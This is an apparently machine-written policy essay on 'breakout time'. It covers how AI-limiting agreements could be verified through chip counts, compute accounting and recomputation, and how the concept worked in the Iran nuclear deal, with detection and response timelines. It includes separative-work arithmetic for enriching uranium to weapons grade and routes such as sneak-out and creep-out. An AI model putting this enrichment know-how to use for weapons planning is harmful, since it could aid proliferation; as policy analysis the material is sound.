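# Breakout time and the value of verification when dangerous AI can be built quickly

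## What an agreement to limit AI would restrict, and what inspectors could check

Breakout time is the time a party would need, once it decides to break an agreement, to get what the agreement forbids. The term comes from nuclear arms control and became widely familiar through the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The negotiators of that deal aimed to keep Iran a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. Several research groups have since worked out how states might limit AI development, usually with the United States and China as the main parties. Breakout time matters for both kinds of agreement because an inspector's finding that everyone is complying is less reassuring if a party could quickly stop complying and get what the agreement forbids.

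### How developers build a large model

A large AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine its output for a given input. Developers set most of the weights during pretraining, when the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next batch slightly better. This takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Post-training is any further training of an existing model. It includes fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference is the everyday running of the model, for customers or for the developer's own staff.

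A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can skip pretraining and go straight to post-training. Post-training often costs far less, though developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning too. Training a model and running it for customers use much the same chips, so a data centre that runs models for customers this week can train one next week.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. It equals the number of chips, times the operations per second each chip can do, times the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, times the length of training in seconds. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand of them, running at 40 per cent of full speed for thirty days (2.6 million seconds), do 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million, or roughly 10^25 operations. A hundred thousand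 of them would do the same number in three days, if the developer could keep them all running at 40 per cent. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work.

Proposals count chips and compute largely because the other ingredients of AI are so hard to count. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. Chips are also hard to make. Fewer than twenty facilities in the world fabricate the most advanced ones, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 survey by Scher and Thiergart from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). But Harack and colleagues warn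 that the best consumer graphics cards come close to specialised AI chips in capability, so an agreement would have to cover them or make them much less useful for AI work.

### What the rule could be about

The most familiar proposal is a ceiling on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. A verifier would compare records of which jobs ran on which chips, and for how long, with physical traces such as power draw and network traffic. The limit is attractive because it is a single number, but compute is only a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart use this proxy in their own analysis and expect it to become less reliable. Post-training and inference on existing models can create danger without a large new training run, and algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability, so dangerous training runs can fall below a fixed ceiling.

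An agreement could instead cap the number of chips a party holds, or require all of them to sit in registered buildings. Inspectors would count the chips, match their serial numbers against a registry, and follow new chips from the factory to the rack. The number and location of chips are about the easiest things to observe in AI verification, but they don't show what the chips are computing.

A capability limit comes closest to what people worry about. It would forbid models that can, for example, give expert help with a biological weapon, and the verifier would test models for that ability. Both sides need assurance that the tested model is the one in use and that testing won't leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart see a partial answer in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. They are less hopeful about the tests, since the science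 of evaluating models is young. Testing also comes late, because it can find a forbidden capability only after someone has built it.

A draft agreement from MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. Most AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips, so inspectors could check much of it by monitoring how chips are used. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each company log the purpose and GPU-hours of every job (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), then publish the share of compute used for each purpose. In their example, research on new capabilities takes 66 per cent of a company's compute without a limit and 20 per cent with one. They concede that their basic logging method would not withstand companies with a strong motive to cheat, but argue that extra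 auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent. These checks would still miss ideas developed without using chips.

### Three verification tasks

Nearly all of these rules leave a verifier with the same work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, break it into parts, three of which concern how parties use their chips. (Another is the testing of models.)

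One task is to confirm that a developer used its computing as declared. The developer declares that a certain job trained a certain model with certain code and data. The verifier reruns selected pieces of the job in a data centre that both sides trust and checks whether the results match. To stop the developer from inventing an innocent account afterwards, the system records a cryptographic commitment while the job is running. This is a short string, computed from the data, that reveals nothing about the data but would not match any substitute. The method is called recomputation, and engineers have started to build it.

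Amodo, the hardware firm behind *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, is piloting such a system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

Another task is compute accounting, which means confirming that known data centres have no large undeclared jobs. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If the jobs that pass the verifier's checks add up to 7 million, then 200,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, enough for about 3 × 10^23 operations at 40 per cent of full speed. That is too little for a training run of 10^25 operations at this site, but enough for a good deal of fine-tuning, and thirty-five such sites could reach 10^25 by pooling their unexplained chip-hours. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training spread over many sites will work with little loss of efficiency.

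Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method that avoids some of this bookkeeping. Inspectors would confine chips to small groups, of 128 for instance, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A slow connection can carry text answers but not the updates that chips must exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could confirm the wiring through cameras and inspections, without reading the developer's code.

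The remaining task is to find undeclared data centres. Satellites, electricity records, spies and whistleblowers help, but Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory onwards. From a distance, an AI chip looks like any other computer, and they think searching for buildings might work only for sites with more than about 50,000 chips. Millions of AI chips were already in use when they wrote, and they knew of no central register of them.

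A failure at any of the three tasks can undo success at the others. Lifland (2026) observes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a cheat can evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. Scale matters too. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for uses of thousands of chips over several months, and a few weeks of post-training could fall below that scale.

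### What is feasible, and how soon

Harack and colleagues rated whether several kinds of agreement could be verified today and after five years of serious effort. Rules about computing in data centres went from unverifiable to verifiable, and detection of AI emergencies went from "no" to "maybe". Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons were rated difficult both times. The ratings assume rapid algorithmic progress, which makes the favourable result for data centres more impressive. However, the five years would start only when governments began the work.

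How long installation takes depends mostly on whether anyone has to redesign the AI chip. Harack and colleagues think that separate monitoring hardware, placed in network equipment for example, might take as little as several months of focused effort. New features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. Scher and Thiergart give estimates for particular measures, assuming strong political support:

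| Measure | What it would show | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | Where each party says its chips are | Under 1 year |
| Physical count with serial numbers | Whether the declared chips are there | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of entrances and perimeters | Whether chips enter or leave | Under 2 years |
| Chips that reveal their location by how fast they answer distant servers | Roughly where each chip is | 2–4 years |
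| Sealed security processor beside an existing chip | Location, and possibly what the chip is doing | 1–2 years to develop, about 1 more to produce and fit |

The last row gives a much longer time than "several months", probably because a tamper-proof box that a hostile state cannot open is harder to make than a narrow monitoring device. The longer estimate seems safer for planning against such a state. This is compatible with Baker and colleagues' view that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation, while a determined state could probably circumvent the hardware methods until much more research is done.

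These measures also differ in how long their results stay true. A physical count is a snapshot check, an inspection that shows whether a party complies on the day of the visit. The day after inspectors find every serial number in its place, the operator can move the chips elsewhere or start a forbidden training run on them where they are. Continuous monitoring uses instruments or records that cover a facility without gaps between visits. Cameras that film the racks and send a feed to the other side would show someone removing the chips, but to detect the training run, the verifier also needs continuous data from power meters, network taps or logs.

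### Where matters stand in December 2026

The verification tools are still at the pilot stage. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Specialists are more guarded but do not contradict this. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further testing.

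Political interest has grown faster than the hardware. In June, Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A bill from US senator Bernie Sanders, reported in September, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

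Britain has gone further than any other government in asking for an international agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The list does not include a ceiling on compute, chips or research. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants this agreement before it passes its own AI law. The United States may resist. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) reports that a White House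 official said the United States would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies.

In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). China's account of the meeting includes Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but mentions neither limits nor inspections (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for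 continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

The United States restricts chip exports to China, and Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence. These controls are unilateral and give neither country a right to inspect the other's data centres. No government has announced a mutual, verified limit on training compute, chips, capabilities or research, so probably none is in force.

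Suppose governments agreed to limit AI, installed cameras and meters, and found every declared chip doing permitted work. If every party is complying today, how long would that last after one changed its mind?

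## Breakout time in the Iran nuclear deal

In the debate over Iran, breakout time meant how long the country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear bomb. Producing the uranium is probably the hardest part of building a bomb, but Iran would still have to turn it from a gas into metal, shape the metal into a core, assemble the core with explosives and a detonator, and fit the device onto a missile.

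Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Almost all the rest is U-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment means raising the share of U-235. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent U-235.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, sets the amount of material that counts as enough for a bomb, which it calls a "significant quantity". Its glossary, as quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, defines the term as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium, the amount is 25 kilograms of U-235, according to an older edition of the glossary on the website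 of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Other accounts give 25 or 27 kilograms of uranium, partly because some weigh only the U-235 and others weigh the uranium that contains it. At 90 per cent enrichment, about 28 kilograms of uranium contains 25 kilograms of U-235.

The IAEA's amount includes an allowance for material lost in manufacturing. Kelsey Davenport notes in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) that experienced nuclear states have built warheads with less. Davenport expects that Iran, which has never tested a device, would need at least the full amount.

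### Calculating the time

Iran enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. The heavier U-238 drifts towards the wall, so the gas near the middle has a slightly higher share of U-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, where each stage passes its slightly richer gas to the next.

Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU). Breakout time in years is the SWU needed for a bomb divided by the total SWU the centrifuges do in a year. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general of the IAEA, gave figures for Iran in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute fact sheet written shortly before the 2015 deal. Enriching enough natural uranium for a bomb takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, had been averaging between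 0.75 and 1 SWU a year, and Heinonen used the higher figure. Iran was running about 9,000 of them, so it would have needed 5,000 ÷ (9,000 × 1) = 0.56 years, or between six and seven months.

A standard formula reproduces the figure of about 5,000 SWU. Uranium in which a share x of the atoms is U-235 has a value per kilogram of V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)), which is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. The separative work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the total value of what went in. A plant that makes 27.8 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium and leaves 0.35 per cent U-235 in its waste must process about 6,900 kilograms of natural uranium, which has a total value of 33,590. The waste has a value of about 38,560 and the product 49, so the work is 49 + 38,560 − 33,590, or roughly 5,020 SWU. A plant with uranium to spare can leave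 more U-235 in the waste and do less work. At 0.4 per cent, the total falls to about 4,700 SWU.

The same division gives the time for other numbers of machines. The right-hand column shows how a stock of partly enriched gas changes that time. The last entry in that column comes from the formula, and the others come from Heinonen.

| IR-1 centrifuges | Where the number comes from | Starting from natural uranium | Using a stock of gas enriched to about 3.5 per cent |
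|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | All those Iran had installed by 2015 | 3.3 months | 4–6 weeks |
| 9,000 | Those it was running | 6.7 months | 3 months |
| 6,500 | Press reports of the coming deal | 9.2 months | 7–8 months, with only 500 kg of gas |
| 5,060 | The deal as signed | 11.9 months | About 10 months, with only 300 kg of gas |

### Why a stock of partly enriched uranium shortens the time

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent U-235 is done by the time it reaches 3.5 per cent. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235. At 3.5 per cent it has about 28, at 20 per cent it has four, and at 90 per cent it has one for every nine atoms of U-235. At 3.5 per cent, the centrifuges have therefore removed about four fifths of the U-238 atoms that must be removed to reach 90 per cent.

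The formula gives a similar result. Enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes 1,300 to 1,500 SWU when starting from 3.5 per cent gas, rather than 5,000, a reduction of about 70 per cent. Heinonen's more cautious estimates showed the time falling by a little over half, from six or seven months to three. Only about a tenth of the work remains once the gas is at 20 per cent, as Davenport says.

In 2015 Iran had between 7.5 and 8 tonnes of the 3.5 per cent gas, enough for several bombs. If the deal had cut the centrifuges to 5,060 but left that stock alone, Iran could have produced a bomb's worth in three to five months, depending on whether one uses the formula or Heinonen's ratio. The deal therefore capped the stock at 300 kilograms of gas, which contains about 200 kilograms of uranium. A bomb's worth takes roughly 1,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, according to Gary Gambill of the Foreign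 Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. The permitted stock was about a fifth of that, so Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium.

With both limits in place, breakout would by this arithmetic take about ten months if every IR-1 does 1 SWU a year, and thirteen and a half if each does 0.75. The US government's estimate of a year falls inside that range. The government had a better basis for its estimate than outsiders did, because the United States reportedly had its own cascade of IR-1s on which to test its assumptions. But small differences in assumptions change the estimate considerably. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, calculated one year for 6,000 IR-1s and 500 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Heinonen calculated between seven and eight months for nearly the same conditions.

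### Better centrifuges and the same number of machines

Everything so far assumes the IR-1, an old and inefficient design. Heinonen rated its successor, the IR-2m, at 5 SWU a year. At that rate, the 1,000 IR-2ms Iran had installed could have produced a bomb's worth in a year on their own. Newer designs such as the IR-8 were still in development. Heinonen cited estimates that they would be ten to twenty times as efficient as the IR-1, while Gambill's sources put the IR-8 at seven to sixteen times.

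Suppose Iran had replaced its 5,060 IR-1s with machines ten times as productive. An inspector counting centrifuges would still have found 5,060, but the time needed to produce a bomb's worth of uranium would have fallen from about a year to five weeks, even if Iran had started from natural uranium. Algorithmic progress has a similar effect in AI. A limit on the number of centrifuges or chips leaves less breakout time as each machine achieves more.

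The negotiators could deal with this problem because centrifuges are physical objects. Heinonen thought Iran would need at least three years to get the newer machines working on a semi-industrial scale, and inspectors could watch the workshops that made the parts. A better training algorithm, by contrast, can run on chips already installed, without new hardware for inspectors to watch.

### What the deal limited

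The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, to give the deal its full name, took effect in January 2016. Iran agreed it with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In return for limits on its nuclear programme, Iran got relief from sanctions. The main limits on uranium restricted the quantities in the breakout calculation, as a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association (2021) sets out:

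- Iran could install 6,104 IR-1s and enrich uranium with 5,060 of them, for ten years.
- It could not build up a stock of enriched uranium using more advanced centrifuges, and could test only limited numbers and types of them, for ten years.
- It could not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent or hold more than 300 kilograms of gas at that level, for fifteen years.
- It could not enrich uranium at Fordow, a plant buried deep underground, for fifteen years.

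The deal also blocked Iran from building a bomb with plutonium, the other material that can fuel one. Iran had to redesign an unfinished reactor at Arak so it would produce only a fraction of a bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and had to send the used fuel abroad.

The limits would have meant little without inspectors to confirm them. The IAEA could visit the main enrichment sites daily, and it continuously monitored centrifuge workshops and uranium mines. It could ask to see any other site in Iran, including military ones, and disputes over access had to be resolved within 24 days. The Arms Control Association argues that Iran could not have removed every trace of nuclear material in that time.

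### The estimate from 2013 to 2020

Before an interim agreement in 2013, analysts put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Iran was operating more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent, nearly enough for a bomb if enriched further. Under the interim agreement, Iran stopped enriching to that level and diluted or converted the stock. The 2015 deal raised the estimate to about twelve months, and US intelligence still estimated about one year in January 2019.

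By then the United States had left the deal. Donald Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, had recently told the Senate that he had seen no evidence that Iran was cheating. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them step by step. By June 2020 it had 1,088 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, more than enough for one bomb if enriched further, and was running several hundred advanced centrifuges. Estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months, and by December they were between three and four months.

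Iran later went much further and enriched uranium to 60 per cent. In June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to that level. The IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

By the same formula, enriching a bomb's worth of uranium from 60 to 90 per cent takes between 60 and 75 SWU, less than 2 per cent of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. The 5,060 old centrifuges that the deal allowed could do this in about five days, not counting the time to rearrange the cascades.

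### War, and a stock that nobody can find

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the attack. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running at the time, according to Murphy's (2026) Reuters report, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran then stopped inspectors from visiting the bombed sites.

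The deal ended in October 2025. Britain, France and Germany had restored UN sanctions the month before, and Iran declared that it was no longer bound by the deal. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. The memorandum called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to US officials quoted in the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026).

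The talks that followed have stalled. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad under any deal. On 1 December, Trump told reporters that the United States was no longer looking for an agreement (Xiong 2026, *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*).

The figure of 440.9 kilograms is an estimate of the uranium stockpile on 13 June 2025, and the IAEA cannot establish the stock's present size, make-up or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but by November 2026 it had gone a year and a half without one.

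The IAEA noted in a report to member states on 13 November that there was regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where it believes Iran stores enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests that the agency fears Iran may be moving some of the uranium towards the new enrichment plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

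Outsiders can no longer calculate Iran's breakout time with any confidence, because inspectors have lost access. The inspectors had been watching for cheating and also supplying the numbers for the calculation. Iran might need a few months or less to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb if it can reach its 60 per cent enriched uranium and has a few hundred working centrifuges. It could take far longer if the uranium is under rubble or the centrifuges are gone.

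### Three ways to get the uranium

The twelve-month estimate was for an open breakout, in which a country uses its declared facilities to reach the forbidden capability quickly, with little attempt to hide it. Iran has never tried this. American negotiators were concerned that Iran might expel the inspectors and use all its centrifuges to make weapons-grade uranium. Most of the centrifuges were at Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment plant. Gambill thought a breakout there would fail because the site was vulnerable to air attack, and considered Fordow the only place where Iran could complete one under attack.

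Fordow is also the best-known Iranian example of preparation for a sneak-out, which means reaching the forbidden capability through hidden facilities. Iran built the plant in secret, and the public learned of it only in 2009. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Outside experts' estimates of how long these would take to enrich enough natural uranium for a bomb ranged from one to four years. Heinonen also described a mixed route in which Iran would make low-enriched gas at a declared plant and finish enriching it at a secret one. The secret plant could then be much smaller, because the declared plant would already have done most of the enrichment.

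Creep-out means shortening one's breakout time in small steps, each too minor to provoke a response. Heinonen saw an example in the interim agreement of 2013, under which Iran's stock of uranium gas enriched to 3.5 per cent should have stayed below 7.5 tonnes. None of the IAEA's later reports showed it below that level, but the talks continued. Gambill expected something similar under a final deal. Iran would have to keep shipping out or converting new material to keep the stock small, so it could blame a broken conversion plant or a delayed shipment while the stock grew.

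In 2016, Iran slightly exceeded its limit for heavy water, a material used in some reactors that make plutonium. Iran argued that the limit was only a guideline. Inspectors spotted the excess quickly, and the deal's joint commission ruled that the limit was binding. After 2019, Iran committed larger breaches in steps, but it announced them in advance and offered to reverse them if sanctions ended. Although Davenport interpreted these breaches as bargaining, they still shortened Iran's estimated breakout time from a year to a few months.

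### Does the measure mean anything?

Gambill argued early in 2015 that the one-year target was close to meaningless, because enough uranium for one bomb would be no use to Iran. Iran would have to test a bomb before anyone could be sure the design worked, and the test would use up the material. It would then have revealed its intentions without having a weapon to deter an attack. Iran would therefore need enough uranium for at least two bombs, and preferably more in case a test failed. Gambill suspected that the one-year figure owed its importance to American politics, and quoted Gary Samore, a former White House official, who said the administration needed it to sell the deal to Congress and to allies.

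Supporters of the deal agreed that Iran was very unlikely to break out for a single bomb, but drew the opposite conclusion, that a one-bomb estimate is a cautious minimum. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* argues that more bombs need more uranium, which takes longer to make and gives others more chance to notice. This argument works well for the deal as signed, since 5,060 IR-1s starting from natural uranium would need about three years to make enough for three bombs. It works much less well for a country with a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, because the same machines would need about two weeks, and Gambill's distinction between one bomb and several would hardly matter.

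Gambill's practical worries have held up better. One was that the deal would let Iran disconnect its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. The Institute for Science and International Security found no way to disable them that would take Iran more than six months to reverse. If Iran had started from natural uranium with 5,060 centrifuges and brought the number back up to 18,000 after six months, it would have had enough enriched uranium for a bomb in under eight months instead of twelve. The US estimate of a year therefore depended on how quickly Iran could restart its old centrifuges, which is harder to know than how many it was running.

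Gambill also doubted that more time would help much. He argued that the United States or Israel could bomb the enrichment plants within weeks, and that a government already racing for a bomb would be unlikely to negotiate. In his view, knowing that an attack was the only possible response might deter Iran better than a long period of talks. The physicist David Albright, whom Gambill quotes, saw a short breakout time as a problem because it would leave no choice except force. Heinonen divided breakout time into the time needed to detect a violation and the time needed to act on it, and thought even a year could be short if Iran hid what it was doing.

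Another objection is that governments were measuring the wrong path to a bomb. Acton (2014) wrote in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* that if Iran went for a bomb, it would almost certainly build a secret military programme alongside the declared one. Acton therefore wanted the United States to accept more centrifuges in exchange for greater transparency. US intelligence agencies also thought a secret programme more likely than an open dash. Past cases give this view some support. Heinonen recalled that the Soviet centrifuge programme went undetected for years and that inspectors were slow to find the Iraqi and Libyan ones.

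The final deal included much of the transparency that Acton wanted, along with tight limits on centrifuges. The limits probably helped against secret plants too. With fewer declared centrifuges in use, Iran had less excuse to buy parts that it could divert to a hidden site. The cap on enriched gas also meant that a hidden plant would have to start largely from natural uranium. At Heinonen's rate, a secret plant with 3,000 IR-1s would need about twenty months starting from natural uranium, compared with six to nine months if it had a large stock of 3.5 per cent gas. Acton was probably right that Iran was more likely to use a secret plant than its declared ones, but a deal that gave up centrifuge limits for transparency would have made the secret path easier.

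Davenport supported the deal but thought people relied too much on breakout time, because it measures what a country can do, not what it intends. Between May 2019 and June 2020, Iran's breakout time fell by at least half, yet the US State Department reported in 2020 that Iran was not doing the key work needed to design a weapon. Breakout time also leaves out the time needed to turn the uranium into a bomb. Former US officials put this at about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 gave six months for the uranium and two years for a finished bomb. Davenport feared that governments that treat the breakout deadline as the last chance to act might start a war too early, and that bombing could persuade Iran that it needed nuclear weapons.

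Capacity is still worth measuring, and Davenport did not propose to stop. A government can change its mind overnight, but thousands of centrifuges take months or years to install, so a long breakout time offers some protection if a judgement about intentions turns out to be wrong. Measuring the time needed to enrich the uranium, rather than to finish the bomb, also makes practical sense because enrichment needs large plants and a supply of uranium that inspectors can follow from the mine. Once a country has the enriched uranium, it can shape a metal core and fit it to a missile in ordinary workshops, where inspectors may not see the work.

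## When a warning comes early enough to matter

Iran's one-year breakout time would have given other governments a full year to stop it only if they had learned of the violation on the day it began. Inspectors need time to find a violation, and governments need time to agree on a response and carry it out. Detection time runs from the start of a violation until the other side has evidence it is willing to act on. Response time is how long the other side then takes to decide what to do and finish doing it. A warning is early enough only if

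detection time + response time < breakout time

Inspectors have to detect a violation within the response window, which is the breakout time minus the response time. If breakout takes twelve months and the response takes four, they have eight months to detect it.

### What was left of Iran's year

In the Washington Institute fact sheet, Heinonen estimated how long it would take to detect and respond to an Iranian breakout. If Iran made no effort to hide it, the IAEA would need at most two weeks to notice. The agency would then raise its finding with the Iranian authorities, and its Board of Governors, a committee of member states, would need another week or two to refer the matter to the UN Security Council. That would leave about eleven months of the one-year breakout time.

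Inspectors would need much longer to confirm concealed enrichment. They would depend on environmental samples, such as particles collected from surfaces near the centrifuges, and the laboratory results would take at least two months. If the results showed uranium enriched above the permitted level, inspectors would take more samples and consider Iran's explanations, which would add at least another month.

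Heinonen concluded that governments would have only three or four months to act, although subtracting three months from a twelve-month breakout time leaves nine. His figure fits better with the seven or eight months of breakout time he had calculated for the terms then in the press. Subtracting three months for the samples and up to a month for the Board would leave three to five months.

Even these estimates assume that governments believe the inspectors. If a laboratory finds something odd, Iran could add months to the detection time by disputing the result, or whether the agreement forbade the activity at all. Allies can be hard to convince too. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Brad Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recalls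 that many friendly governments concluded that Washington could not keep its evidence straight. Roberts adds that some must have found it easier to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing anyone.

### What happens after detection

The strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, worried about this long before Iran had a programme. In the RAND memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of getting caught would not deter a government unless it expected the consequences to outweigh the gains. In a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, which Roberts quotes at length, he added that even near-certain detection would not deter a government "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

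Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response to a violation. Restorative measures, such as resuming nuclear tests, put the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement. They deter weakly, because a country that cheats gains if it escapes detection and is no worse off than without the agreement if it is caught. Punitive measures deter better because they leave the violator worse off, but the injured country has to pay for larger forces and risk a faster arms race. Iklé doubted that governments would accept these burdens, and he expected little from world opinion because people forget violations so quickly. Later experience supports his pessimism. Ifft, in a working paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, calls the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

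American officials eventually turned the idea into a test for treaties. The Reagan administration applied it in 1988 to the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, on the later nuclear treaty New START, quotes the negotiator Paul Nitze's definition. Verification is effective if the United States would notice any militarily significant breach early enough to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

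Under Nitze's standard, inspectors may miss small violations. New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so a few hidden ones would have changed little, and building enough to matter would have taken a long time. But the standard is also demanding, because the response has to take away what the violator gained, and punishment afterwards is not enough.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want warnings of AI violations to be "early and reliable", where early means before a country gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage. A warning one day before the country gained that advantage would meet this standard but not Nitze's, because it would leave only a day to respond.

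### The IAEA's deadlines

The IAEA had to turn "timely" into numbers so that it could decide how often to inspect. It began with conversion time, meaning how long a country would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimates assume the worst, that the country has already built the workshops, tested the processes and assembled the rest of the device. The 2001 edition of the IAEA safeguards glossary also gives a goal for how soon inspectors should detect the removal of each kind of material:

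| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary keeps the same conversion times. The detection deadlines are as long as the conversion itself, and three or four times as long for metal, so a warning that arrives at the deadline leaves no time to respond.

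Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, found the one-month goal puzzling. The estimate of seven to ten days seemed sound, since the dates of uranium shipments in 1945 showed that Los Alamos must have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But seven to ten days is too short for diplomacy, and even for IAEA staff to write their report and the Board to pass it to the Security Council. Slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) make the same comparison and conclude that timely detection is not possible for these metals.

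The usual remedy is to keep such material out of a country, or at least keep the stock small, because no inspection schedule can leave enough time to respond. The 2015 deal, for example, capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

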